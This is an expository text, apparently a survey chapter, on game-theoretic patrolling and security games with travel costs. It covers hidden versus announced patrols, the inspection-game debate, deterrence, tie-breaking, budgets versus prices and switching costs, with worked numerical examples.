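The patrol stays the same until the near trip costs 2 and the far trip costs 8. At those costs the guard is equally happy to go near, go far or stay at home. If the fuel price then rises even slightly, the near trips stop and the guard goes out on half as many days. The expected loss from the attack jumps from 4 to 6, and the average trip cost falls from 6 to 4. The total is 10 both before and after the jump, so a defender who watches only the total would miss the change.

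The guard stops visiting the near site and keeps visiting the far one, even though the far site has the higher path cost. If the guard stopped visiting the far site instead, the attacker would always go there, and the guard would then gain by making the trip, because its path cost of 10 is less than the loss of 12 it would prevent.

The general rule is a direct calculation from the model, not a published theorem. Take one guard who can cover one target per trip. Let $v_i$ be the loss from a successful attack on target $i$, $k_i$ the cost of a trip there, $a_i$ the chance that the attacker hits it and $p_i$ the chance that the guard is there. A trip to $i$ prevents an expected loss of $a_i v_i$ and costs $k_i$. A guard who mixes several trips must find them equally worthwhile, so $a_i v_i-k_i$ equals the same number $\mu$ for every defended target, and $a_i=(k_i+\mu)/v_i$. While the attacker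 hits only defended targets, these probabilities add up to 1, which gives

$$\mu=\frac{1-\sum_i k_i/v_i}{\sum_i 1/v_i},$$

where the sums run over the defended targets. If the cost-to-value ratios $k_i/v_i$ add up to less than 1, then $\mu$ is positive, every trip beats staying at home, and the guard goes out every day. The patrol then follows from two conditions: $v_i(1-p_i)$ must be the same at every defended target, and the $p_i$ must add up to 1. Neither condition contains a cost, so the patrol is the one the guard would use if travel were free.

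If the ratios add up to more than 1, the attacker can't attack every target often enough to make every trip worthwhile. The guard starts to spend some days at home, which makes every defended target more attractive, until the least valuable of them would be no better for the attacker than the others even if it were unguarded. The guard then stops visiting that target. If the remaining ratios still add up to more than 1, the guard stops visiting the next least valuable target too. The attacker hits each target that is still defended with probability $k_i/v_i$ and puts the remaining probability on the most valuable target that the guard no longer visits.

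In the two-site example, the ratios in the second row are $1/6$ and $4/12$, which add up to 0.5. In the third row they add up to 1.25, so the guard stops visiting the near site, and the far site's ratio of 0.83 becomes its attack probability. In the last row the far site's ratio alone is above 1, so the guard never leaves home.

A game with three sites worth 20, 15 and 12, all equally expensive to reach, behaves like this:

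| Cost of any trip | Sum of the three ratios | Guard (20, 15, 12, home) | Attack (20, 15, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 1/4, 1/3, 5/12 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 1/4, 1/3, 5/12 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2/5, 1/5, 0, 2/5 | 3/10, 2/5, 3/10 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1/4, 0, 0, 3/4 | 3/5, 2/5, 0 |

The attack doesn't move here either, as long as the ratios stay below 1. A cost that is the same for every trip gives the guard no reason to prefer one site to another, so the attacker doesn't have to compensate. The attack shifts when costs differ between sites, moving towards those with above-average path costs.

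With several guards who each cover one target, the $p_i$ add up to the number of guards instead of 1. This makes more targets worth defending, but the test is the same. The test also works when the two sides value the targets differently, as long as $v_i$ in the ratio is the defender's loss. In the escape-road version, both sites are worth 12 to the attacker. If each trip costs 3, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.25, and the guard goes out every day and splits the days evenly between the sites. If each trip costs 5, the ratios add up to 1.25, and the guard stays at home.

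Wu and Amin (2018) prove a similar rule in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*. Their defender protects facilities such as road links, pays the same amount for each and can protect any number at once. The attacker hits one facility or none and pays to attack. They show that this game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. In equilibrium, the probability of an attack on any facility is at most the cost of protecting it divided by the damage from attacking it. There are again two regimes, depending on whether the sum of these ratios over the facilities worth attacking is more or less than 1.

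Applied to sites worth 6 and 12, with an attack cost of 3, their formulas give the following:

| Cost of protecting a site | Protection (near, far) | Attack (near, far, none) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 5 | 0, 1/2 | 7/12, 5/12, 0 |

Because this attacker can choose not to attack, a higher protection cost at first leads to more attacks without reducing protection. The defender leaves the less valuable site unprotected only when the ratios exceed 1.

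### Routes that cover several targets

In Wu and Amin's game, every facility costs the same to protect, so two plans with the same coverage probabilities cost the same on average, and those probabilities are enough to describe the patrol. With patrol routes, two plans can have the same coverage but different costs. In the earlier example, sites A and B are on one side of town and C and D are on the other. Suppose each site is worth 12, a route that stays on one side costs 1, and a route that crosses town to visit A and C or B and D costs 3.

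If travel were free, the defender could alternate between the two short routes, alternate between the two long ones, or mix all four, as long as each site was covered half the time. The attacker's expected payoff would be 6 in every case. Once the routes have costs, the defender uses only the short ones, because switching to them from the long ones saves 2 a day without changing any site's coverage. Even a one-cent difference in cost would have the same effect.

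In any game with hidden patrols and attack payoffs that sum to zero, small enough path costs leave the defender's worst-case loss from an attack unchanged. The defender is solving a linear program, and after a small enough change to its objective, every optimal solution is one that was already optimal. The defender therefore picks the patrol with the lowest path cost among those that minimize the worst-case loss.

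The patrol with the lowest path cost may protect less well against an attacker who makes mistakes. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' three-target game, the patrol visits target 2 on a third of days and target 3 on the rest. They recommend adding target 1 to every trip to target 3, in case an attacker ends up at target 1 by mistake. If the extra stop has even a tiny cost, the equilibrium patrol makes it on only half of the trips to target 3, the fewest that keep the worst-case loss at 2. A defender who wants to stop at target 1 on every trip to target 3 must accept the extra path cost, even though the additional stops bring no gain against an attacker who makes no mistakes.

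### The inspection game

Political scientists long argued about the same effect in a model of crime and policing. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) considers drivers who may speed and police who may enforce the limit. Drivers want to speed only if the police are absent. The police want to enforce the limit only if drivers are speeding, because enforcement has a cost. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides randomize.

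In a later experiment, reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), a citizen gains 5 from a crime and pays a penalty if an inspector checks. An inspection costs the inspector 5 and earns 10 if it uncovers a crime. The inspector is indifferent when the crime rate times 10 equals 5, so the equilibrium crime rate is one half. The citizen is indifferent when the inspection rate times the penalty equals 5, so the equilibrium inspection rate is 83% with a penalty of 6 and 20% with a penalty of 25. Raising the penalty from 6 to 25 therefore cuts inspections by about three quarters but doesn't change the equilibrium crime rate.

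The equilibrium crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by its reward, which is the cost-to-value ratio in the patrol game. If protecting a single site worth 12 costs a guard 4, the guard is willing to go only if the probability of an attack is at least one third.

Tsebelis gave the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to the mistake of treating an opponent's behavior as fixed when the opponent will react to yours. A patrol manager could easily make this mistake. When a near trip costs 1 and a far trip costs 4, attacks split evenly between the two sites. Suppose fuel prices rise by half, so the trips cost 1.5 and 6. A manager who assumes the even split will continue will calculate that a near trip prevents a loss of 3 for 1.5, while a far trip prevents a loss of 6 for 6. The manager will therefore send the guard to the near site every day. Attackers who notice will move to the far site,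 and the defender will lose 13.5 a day instead of the 8.5 it would have lost with the old patrol.

Tsebelis extended the argument to games with many options. He claimed that if a game has no equilibrium in definite plans, changing one player's payoffs either changes which plans that player mixes or changes only the opponent's probabilities. In the two-site example, the first case corresponds to crossing the threshold and the second to staying below it. He also wrongly claimed that such a game has only one mixed equilibrium. The four-site game has no equilibrium in definite plans, and it has infinitely many mixed ones when travel is free.

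He advised changing the monitoring agency's payoffs to reduce violations. For a patrol, this could mean opening a second base that cuts the cost of a far trip from 4 to 1. The share of attacks on the far site would then fall from a half to a third, and the defender's total from 7 to 5. The guard would still go far two days out of three, so counting patrols would not reveal the base's effect.

Bianco and Ordeshook soon replied to Tsebelis in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). Bianco argued that police and public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game. Ordeshook objected to relying on two-person games and alleged technical errors, and Tsebelis defended his analysis. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), also titled *Crime and Punishment*, concluded that Tsebelis's result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how a player is linked to the others,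 including those in a similar position.

The most direct criticism of Tsebelis's result came from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*. They called the result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and argued that it fails when the policy-maker moves first, a case that also matters for announced patrols. When both sides move at once, they found that it holds only if the players choose from separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. A guard choosing between two sites meets the first condition, and the two-site example meets the second as long as the cost of a far trip stays below the threshold of 8.

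These replies narrow Tsebelis's result, but the two-by-two calculation still holds if the players reach the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, citizens and inspectors meet in random pairs and sometimes copy a peer who did better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates circle the equilibrium endlessly. In finite populations, chance eventually leads all the citizens or all the inspectors to behave alike. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are high or barely above the gain from crime than when they are in between.

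If inspectors are far rarer than citizens, the penalty stops mattering in the model. Crime takes over if its initial share is below the ratio of inspection cost to reward, and dies out if it is above. All these outcomes assume that nobody tries a behaviour that has disappeared. Once crime has died out, inspecting has a cost and no reward, so imitation tends to remove it too, and a single newcomer who tried a crime would then run no risk.

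Rauhut and Junker tested more directly, in a laboratory, whether people behave as the equilibrium requires. They had 196 people play 30 rounds for real money, half as citizens who could steal from one another and half as inspectors. A harsher penalty reduced inspections, but by less than the theory predicts. It had a stronger effect on theft, which fell even though the theory predicts it would stay at 50%. They conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully strategic.

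In an experiment with 200 participants, Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, changed the inspectors' incentives instead of the penalty. This is the closest experiment to a change in path costs. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced crime, as Tsebelis would predict, but they also increased inspections, which should not have changed in equilibrium.

*Burden of Inspection Costs and Effectiveness of Environmental Regulations* (Higashida, 2019) compared a rule under which the authorities always pay for inspections with one under which polluters pay in certain circumstances. Polluters complied more often under the second rule, and the inspection rate did not change significantly. The theory predicts this result when inspecting becomes cheaper for the inspector. This is a weaker test than Rauhut's, though, because the rule also changed the polluters' payoffs, and inspections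 did become more frequent when it was uncertain whether environmental damage would occur.

If Rauhut's result carries over to patrols, guards who bear the cost of fuel will make fewer trips to the far site than the equilibrium prescribes. If trips to the near and far sites cost 1 and 4, a guard who responds by splitting the days evenly between them saves 0.5 a day on travel. An attacker who learns of the change will always hit the far site, which raises the expected loss from 4 to 6.

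## When announcing the patrol policy changes the answer

The last two sections assumed that the attacker knew the defender's losses and path costs but could not observe the patrol probabilities. If the defender publishes those probabilities, or the attacker watches long enough to learn them, the best patrol may change, depending on which costs the game includes and whether the two sides value the targets in the same proportions.

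### When only the defender has costs

Suppose the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses in the attack, and the defender alone pays a path cost. Against an announced policy, the attacker picks the target with the largest expected loss, so the defender expects to pay

$$\max_t \sum_r x_r L(r,t)\;+\;\sum_r x_r k(r).$$

The second sum is the same for every target, so it can go inside the maximum:

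$$\max_t \sum_r x_r\bigl(L(r,t)+k(r)\bigr).$$

A defender who announces a policy chooses the probabilities $x_r$ that minimize its expected total, given the attacker's best response. This is the linear program for the augmented zero-sum game, whose solutions are the defender's Nash strategies. The Stackelberg and Nash patrols are therefore the same and give the defender the same expected total. The tie-breaking rule has no effect, as in a zero-sum game without path costs.

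In the two-site example with trips costing 1 and 4, the patrol and the defender's total of 7 are the same whether or not the attacker can see the policy. Only the split of attacks can differ. When the attacker can't see the policy, attacks must be split evenly to keep the guard from changing plans. Once the defender has committed to a policy, the guard can't change plans, so any split is an equilibrium.

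Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, give a more general condition. A leader gains nothing by committing if, against every strategy the leader could announce, the follower's best response is also the worst one for the leader. The defender's path costs don't affect this condition, because they don't depend on the attacker's choice. The condition also still holds if the attacker values every target at a tenth of the defender's loss. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) identifies a weighted zero-sum case of this kind in a game about placing network sensors, and the Nash and Stackelberg payoffs are equal in that case.

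The equivalent zero-sum game counts the attacker's costs as gains for the defender. This is harmless only if the defender can't influence where the attack falls, but a defender who moves first by announcing the patrol policy can influence it.

Leonardos and Melolidakis compare two games that differ only in that the leader gets 8 more in the first whenever the follower chooses the second column. Since the leader doesn't choose the column, both games have the same single Nash equilibrium, which gives the leader 3. By committing to a strategy in advance, the leader can get $9\tfrac13$ in the first game but still only 3 in the second.

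### Deterring the attack

An attacker may choose not to attack if attacking has a cost. Suppose a single site is worth 10 to both sides, an attack costs the attacker 4, and guarding the site all the time costs the defender 12.

If the patrol is hidden, the defender never guards the site, because a day of guarding costs 12 and prevents a loss of only 10 even when an attack is certain. The attacker can work this out, so it attacks. The defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 6.

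Now suppose the defender announces that a guard will be there on 60% of days, chosen at random. An attack succeeds four times in ten, so the attacker expects to gain 4, which equals the cost of attacking. With slightly more coverage, the attacker strictly prefers not to attack. The patrol costs $0.6\times 12=7.2$, and the defender is better off by 2.8.

Deterrence works only if the defender keeps patrolling. Once the attacker stays away, each day's patrol costs money and stops no attack that day, so a defender who could skip patrols unnoticed would want to. An attacker who can't see the patrols expects the defender to skip them, so hidden patrols don't deter. It would be a mistake to cancel the patrol because guarding costs 12 and could save only 10, since that comparison leaves out deterrence.

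A higher attack cost also helps the defender here. If it rises from 4 to 5, a guard on half the days is enough and the patrol costs only 6. With a hidden patrol, the defender still loses 10 after the same change.

Wu and Amin work this out for any number of facilities. In their model, the damage from an attack is the rise in what it costs people to use the system, such as the average cost of a journey on a road network. A facility is vulnerable if this damage is greater than the attack cost. To deter an attack, the defender must protect every vulnerable facility with probability at least

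$$\frac{\text{damage}-\text{attack cost}}{\text{damage}}.$$

If even one vulnerable facility has too little patrol coverage to deter an attack, the attacker is sure to attack something. The probability of an attack is therefore always 0 or 1 when the defender announces the patrol policy, but it can be anything in between when the policy is hidden.

In the earlier example with sites worth 6 and 12 and an attack cost of 3, announcing changes the results as follows:

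| Cost of protecting a site | Policy | Protection (near, far) | Chance of an attack | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hidden | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2 | Announced | 1/2, 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Hidden | 0, 1/2 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | Announced | 1/2, 3/4 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 9 | Either | 0, 1/2 | 1 | 10.5 |

When protecting a site costs less than 4, the defender protects the sites equally often whether or not they announce the policy, but announcing it stops the attacks. The attacker is no worse off, because attacking and staying home were equally good in the hidden game. Between 4 and 8, a defender who keeps the policy hidden stops protecting the near site, while one who announces it protects both sites more often and deprives the attacker of a profitable attack. Above 8, deterrence costs more than it saves, so announcing the policy has no advantage. At a cost of 9, for example, deterring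 the attack would cost the defender 11.25, compared with 10.5 for accepting it.

Wu and Amin's example is a road network with three links, where an attack raises the average traveller's cost from 17 to 20, 19 or 18, depending on the link. If an attack costs 0.5, announcing the patrol policy helps as long as protecting a link costs less than about 1.09. If an attack costs 2.5, only the first link is vulnerable, and protecting it one time in six is enough to deter an attack. Announcing then helps as long as protection costs less than 18, six times the damage an attack would do. If attacks cost nothing, announcing never helps.

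Wu and Amin also consider protection that sometimes fails. If a guard stops only three attacks in four, the site worth 10 needs a guard on 80% of days, which costs 9.6, slightly less than the loss of 10. A guard who stops fewer than six attacks in ten can't deter this attacker even if present every day. How accurately the attacker observes the policy also matters. Wu and Amin mention earlier work in which the first mover's advantage disappears when the other player observes the first move with some error.

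Many papers treat the two kinds of game as interchangeable once they have found an equivalent zero-sum game. Wang and colleagues prove this equivalence for the Nash equilibria of their non-additive security games, then add that "clearly" the set of Stackelberg equilibria is the same. Their broad assumptions let a player choose no targets and let the cost be any function of the chosen set.

The example with a single site worth 10 meets all these assumptions, but the attacker always attacks in its Nash equilibrium and never attacks in its Stackelberg equilibrium, so the statement is false as written. It is true if attacks cost nothing, by the argument at the start of this section. The mistake doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' algorithms, which are for players who move at the same time, but it could mislead a reader who wants to announce a policy. A later paper, *Additive Security Games* (2022),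 cites their work among results on computing both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria.

### Steering the attack to a cheaper target

Even if attacks cost nothing and the attacker always attacks, announcing can change the patrol when the defender and attacker value targets differently. Suppose the near site is worth 6 to both, and the far site is worth 12 to the attacker and 24 to the defender. A trip costs 2 to the near site and 9 to the far site. The defender has one guard, who can make one trip a day or stay home.

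If travel is free, the guard goes near a third of the time and far two thirds, whether the patrol is hidden or announced. This is what Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem on single-target patrols predicts. With the trip costs, the hidden patrol stays the same but the best announced patrol doesn't:

| Policy | Guard (near, far, home) | Attack (near, far) | Loss from the attack | Average trip cost | Total |
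|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.57, 0.43 | 5.73 | 6.67 | 12.40 |
| The same patrol, announced | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1, 0 | 4 | 6.67 | 10.67 |
| Best announced patrol | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 10.50 |

The attacker values the far site twice as highly as the near one, so to keep the attack at the near site, the defender must ensure that an attack on the far site would succeed at most half as often. Every two extra trips to the near site therefore require one extra trip to the far one. A near trip prevents a loss of 6, but it costs 2 and requires half of a far trip, which costs another 4.5. The total is 6.5, so the near trips aren't worth making.

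Most of the gain, however, comes from steering the attack rather than from changing the patrol. Announcing the old patrol saves 1.73, and switching to the best one saves only another 0.17. The switch also depends on fuel prices. If both trips cost a tenth less, the best announced patrol would be the old one again. The hidden patrol would stay the same until both trips cost about 40% more. As costs rise, a defender who announces gives up the near trips much sooner, because the patrol is now meant to protect the far site and let the attack fall on the near one.

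Like deterrence, this policy takes discipline. The defender knows the attack will come at the near site, where a daily trip costing 2 would prevent a loss of 6, but must still leave that site unguarded. If the guard started going there, attackers would notice and move to the far site.

Leonardos and Melolidakis explain why announcing helps in games like this. Suppose both players mix over all their plans in the equilibrium where the patrol policy is hidden. The attacker is then indifferent between its options, and the defender's payoff is an average over them. If some of these options are better for the defender than others, the defender can beat that average by announcing the same patrol, adjusted slightly so that the attacker prefers one of the better options. They prove that the defender can always gain this way unless its Nash strategy is also its cautious maximin strategy, or the payoffs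 contain certain coincidences.

One of their examples looks like a patrolling problem, though they don't present it as one:

| | Stay at home | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Don't patrol | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each cell gives the defender's payoff first. An attack lowers the defender's payoff by 3 whether or not there is a patrol, and patrolling lowers it by 1. If the defender keeps its policy secret, it never patrols, the attacker attacks, and the defender gets 0. If the defender publicly commits to patrolling half the time, the threat of a patrol makes the attacker willing to stay home, and the defender gets 2.5.

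This game is strategically zero-sum, although it fails the weighted-total condition, because Moulin and Vial's definition also includes every two-by-two game in which one player prefers the same plan whatever the other does. The example with a single site worth 10 does meet the weighted-total condition, so commitment can help the defender in games that meet the condition as well as in this special case.

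Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, without coincidences in the payoffs, a leader can beat every Nash equilibrium only by committing to a randomized plan. If the leader's best commitment is a definite plan, it is already part of a Nash equilibrium. Announcing a definite plan can even be a mistake. In an example from *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, the defender can place a sensor in one of two ways and gets −1 from announcing either. If the attacker's choice then stayed fixed, the defender would get 1 by switching to the other placement.

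### When the attacker is indifferent

In all these examples, the best announced policy leaves the attacker indifferent, and the defender's payoff depends on which option the attacker chooses. In the last patrolling example, the defender's total would rise from 10.5 to 16.5 if the attacker chose the far site instead of the near one. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker chooses the near one.

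As in Korzhyk and colleagues' two-by-two game, the defender can move slightly away from the tie instead of relying on an indifferent attacker to choose the option the defender prefers. Guarding the far site on 51% of days instead of 50% makes the near site strictly better for the attacker and lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.09. For the same reason, Wu and Amin don't need to assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. If an indifferent attacker sometimes attacked, the defender would gain by adding slightly more protection, so the attacker must stay away in their equilibrium.

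Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara (2012), in *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs*, give an example in which the attacker does equally well by attacking either of two paths, but the sender loses far more on one than on the other. The sender divides goods between the paths. Attacking the top path does up to 102 of damage and costs the attacker 100, while attacking the bottom path does up to 3 and costs nothing. In equilibrium the sender puts 103/105 of the goods on the top path, because the high attack cost protects it.

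At that split the attacker gains about 0.06 from either attack, but the sender loses about 0.06 if the attacker hits the bottom path and about 100 if the attacker hits the top path. In the hidden game the attacker mixes the two attacks, and the sender loses about 2.9 on average.

A sender who announces the split therefore needs some margin for error. For example, sending 53/105 of the goods along the top path keeps the attacker on the bottom one as long as the attack cost is above 50. The sender loses about 1.5, still half the loss in the hidden game, even after overestimating the attack cost by nearly a factor of two.

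Sometimes the sender can't break the attacker's tie with a small adjustment, as in Okamoto and colleagues' second network, which has only one path. One attack does 5 damage and costs the attacker 3, and another does 3 damage and costs 1, so the attacker gains 2 from either. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium the attacker chooses the second and the sender loses 3, but the attacker could just as well choose the first, and the sender would lose 5.

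Guo, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, find the same problem in ordinary patrolling games where a patrol covers several targets at once. In one example, a single patrol visits either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone, and the attacker has to attack one of the targets. Each cell gives the payoff when the target is covered, then the payoff when it is uncovered.

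| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1, −1 | 100, 0 | 2, −2 | 30, −3 |
| Attacker | −1, 1 | −2, 2 | −3, 3 | −8, 4 |

If the patrol visits the first three targets half the time, all three give the attacker 0 and target 4 gives −2. The tie-breaking rule selects target 2, and the defender expects 50. But no patrol makes target 2 the attacker's single best target. With slightly less coverage of the three targets, the attacker prefers target 3, and with slightly more, target 1, and in either case the defender gets about 0. The defender can count on at most about 8.8, by visiting the first three targets just over 9/14 of the time so that the attacker goes to target 4.

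Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some patrol makes it the attacker's only best choice, which they check with one linear program per target. They then compute the equilibrium as usual but leave out the targets that fail, which takes about as long as the standard method. They tested ten settings with at least three patrols and at least 400 targets, generating 50 random games for each. In 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium was higher than the defender could guarantee. In 4% to 26%, the equilibrium patrol was also not the best available. The payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, so many targets had identical payoffs, which may have made ties more common than they would be with finely graded values.

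Guo and colleagues prove that if patrols can skip targets, the defender can always induce the favourable choice, provided the attacked target has some coverage to reduce. In the patrolling example with trip costs of 2 and 9, the near site has no coverage, but the guard spends half the days at home, so the defender can use some of those days for extra trips to the far site instead. Path costs make ties easier to break in this game because they leave the guard with spare days.

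Committing to a strategy very close to a tie is risky even when the defender can break the tie. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. It proves that, for almost all payoffs, the leader's best commitment is unique and is either a definite plan that is stable or a lottery that is unstable. Since definite plans can't beat the Nash equilibria in such games, every gain from commitment comes with a tie that the follower could break against the leader. By an earlier theorem of von Stengel and Zamir, the leader can still usually get as close as desired to the promised payoff. But near the tie, an attacker who makes small mistakes, or whose values differ slightly from the defender's estimates, may choose the response that is worse for the defender.

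Games with zero-sum attack payoffs, where only the defender has path costs, are among the rare exceptions to Bulinski and colleagues' result. The best patrol in these games is often randomized, and it is stable because all of the attacker's best responses give the defender the same payoff.

For other games, Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for an attacker who might choose any target that is nearly the best. In the example with trip costs of 2 and 9, the defender could guard the far site on 55% of days instead of 50%. The total would rise from 10.5 to 10.95, still below the 12.4 of the hidden game. The attacker would then choose the near site even if the far site were worth 13 to them instead of 12. Without the extra trips, that small error in the defender's estimate would lead the attacker to choose the far site, raising the total to 16.5.

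## Cost as a price or cost as a limit

Every total in the last three sections adds travel costs to attack losses, which requires an exchange rate between money and harm. A defender who doesn't want to choose that rate can set a travel budget instead and minimize the attack loss within it.

### Reasons for each

Krever and colleagues' figures for Lobéké National Park put the cost of a kilometre of patrol at $1.17 and the tourism loss from a dead elephant at $22,966. Extra driving therefore pays for itself if it saves at least one elephant for every 19,600 kilometres. With an exchange rate like this, a park can work out whether a longer route is worthwhile and whether to patrol a remote herd at all. A budget alone isn't enough to answer the second question, because it only sets how much money is available.

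The right rate is hard to find. Someone who values an elephant at more than the tourist revenue it brings in would drive further to protect it, and at an airport the calculation needs a price for human lives. Brown, An and colleagues, in *An Extended Study on Multi-Objective Security Games*, argue that safety, cost and public perception are "not readily comparable", so it is hard to know how to weigh them. They suggest showing decision makers the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

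A budget also suits a warden who gets a fixed fuel allowance each year and gains nothing by leaving some unused. It avoids errors of scale like the one in GUARD's elephant game, because a program that limits spending in dollars and minimizes lost wildlife never has to convert one into the other.

If the attack payoffs sum to zero, a budget leaves the game zero-sum, because travel no longer appears in either payoff. A cap of $B$ on the average cost adds one line to the linear program for the minimax strategy:

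$$\sum_r x_r\,k(r)\le B .$$

A cap on each day's cost restricts the defender much more than a cap on average cost. In the two-site example with trips costing 1 and 4, an average budget of 3 lets the guard visit the far site two days out of three. A limit of 3 on any single day rules out the far trip. The attacker then always hits the far site and the defender loses 12, however often the guard visits the near one. The zero-sum models use this second kind of cap when they limit the length or duration of routes.

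### The frontier in the two-site example

When the patrol is hidden, three patrols mark the corners of the frontier:

| Guard (near, far, home) | Average trip cost | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 12 |

Straight lines join neighbouring corners, because a defender who uses one patrol on some days and its neighbour on the others gets the average of their costs and of their losses. Each unit saved on travel adds 2 to the loss between the first two corners and 3 between the second and third.

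If both trip costs are multiplied by a factor $c$, as if fuel had become more expensive, the three totals become $4+3c$, $6+2c$ and $12$. The first is lowest for $c$ below 2, the second for $c$ between 2 and 3, and the third for $c$ above 3. The patrol jumps at $c=2$ and $c=3$, which are the slopes of the two lines and the same thresholds as before.

A budget of 2.5 falls halfway between the first two corners. The guard goes near on 1/6 of days, goes far on 7/12, and stays home on the rest. An attack at either site then loses the defender 5 on average. No price on the path cost makes this patrol the only best choice. At a factor of 2 its total is 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10, but every other patrol on the line between those two corners has the same total, and at any other factor one of the corners is better.

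The Lagrange multiplier links the two methods. It is the rate at which the lowest achievable loss falls as the budget grows. With a budget of 2.5 the multiplier is 2, because another 0.1 of travel would reduce the loss by 0.2. With a budget of 1 it is 3, and with any budget above 3 it is zero, because a larger budget no longer helps. If travel is charged at the multiplier instead of limited, the best patrol under the budget is still one of the optimal patrols, so the multiplier is the price that the budget implies. A director who sets a budget of exactly 2 implicitly values a unit of money at between 2 and 3 units of attack loss.

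Some defenders face both a price and a budget. In *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022), the defender pays a unit price for protection and can buy only a limited amount, and the budget's multiplier is added to the price. The same is true for the two-site defender, who already counts fuel at its ordinary cost. With a budget of 2.5, one more unit of travel reduces the loss by 2 and costs 1, so the multiplier is the net gain of 1. Adding it to the ordinary price of 1 gives 2, the slope of the line.

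Suppose fuel prices rise by half. A defender who treats cost as a price keeps the same patrol, spends 4.5 instead of 3 and still loses 4 to attacks. A defender with a budget of 3 can afford only two thirds as much travel, so the near trips stop and the loss rises to 6. If prices keep rising, the first defender changes nothing until they reach twice the original level, then stops all near trips at once. The second makes slightly fewer far trips with each increase.

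### Patrols that no price selects

When patrols are hidden and attack payoffs sum to zero, every point on the frontier is best at some price, though it may tie with others. *A Generalized Lagrange-Multiplier Method for Constrained Matrix Games* uses multipliers in a similar setting, where two sides divide limited resources among separate battlefields or supply routes. It shows that the basic properties of these games prevent dents in the frontier, where the method would fail.

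Announced patrols can produce such dents when the two sides value targets differently. In the earlier game, the near site is worth 6 to both sides, the far site is worth 12 to the attacker and 24 to the defender, and trips to them cost 2 and 9. Guarding the far site on half the days costs 4.5 and keeps the attack at the near site, for a loss of 6. With a budget of 3.6, the defender can guard the far site on only 40% of days, so the attack moves there and the loss rises to 14.4.

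A defender who pays a price for travel would never choose that patrol, because at any price either the patrol costing 4.5 or staying at home has a lower total. A method that only tries different prices therefore misses every patrol with an average cost between 0 and 4.5, even though those are the best patrols for a defender with a budget in that range. Brown and colleagues trace the frontier by solving a sequence of problems that each optimize one objective and limit the others, which also finds the patrols where the frontier has a dent.

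The defender may be able to avoid the dent by varying its spending between seasons while keeping the same average. If attackers see each season's announcement, the defender can patrol the far site half the time in four seasons out of five and stay at home in the fifth. The average cost is still 3.6, but the average loss is 9.6.

### When the cost depends on yesterday's position

So far, each trip has started from the same base. In *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs*, Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues (2020) consider a guard who checks one location per round and starts the next round from there. If the guard is at A and the lottery selects E, the shortest path is 6 units long. Checking B first, along the way, would be more convenient but would depart from the equilibrium. Changing a password or reconfiguring a server has the same structure, since the effort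 comes from the change, not from the new setting.

These switching costs can't be subtracted plan by plan, because the cost of checking E depends on where the guard was before. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cost of moving from $i$ to $j$. Liuzzi and colleagues assume that the guard draws each location independently with probabilities $x$, so the chance of being at $i$ in one round and at $j$ in the next is $x_i x_j$. The average switching cost per round is then

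$$\sum_i\sum_j x_i\,x_j\,s_{ij}=x^{\mathsf T}Sx .$$

Suppose the two-site guard sleeps at whichever site it checked last, and moving between the sites costs 3. If it checks the sites with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, it moves on an average of four days out of nine, at an average cost of 4/3 a day.

This term multiplies probabilities together, so the problem is no longer a linear program, and it is also non-convex. "Always near" and "always far" have no switching cost, but tossing a coin between them every day costs 1.5. A search that improves a patrol in small steps can therefore get stuck. If moving cost 7, a guard who always stayed at the near site would lose 12. Adding a few far trips would increase the total, so the search would stop there, even though always guarding the far site loses only 6.

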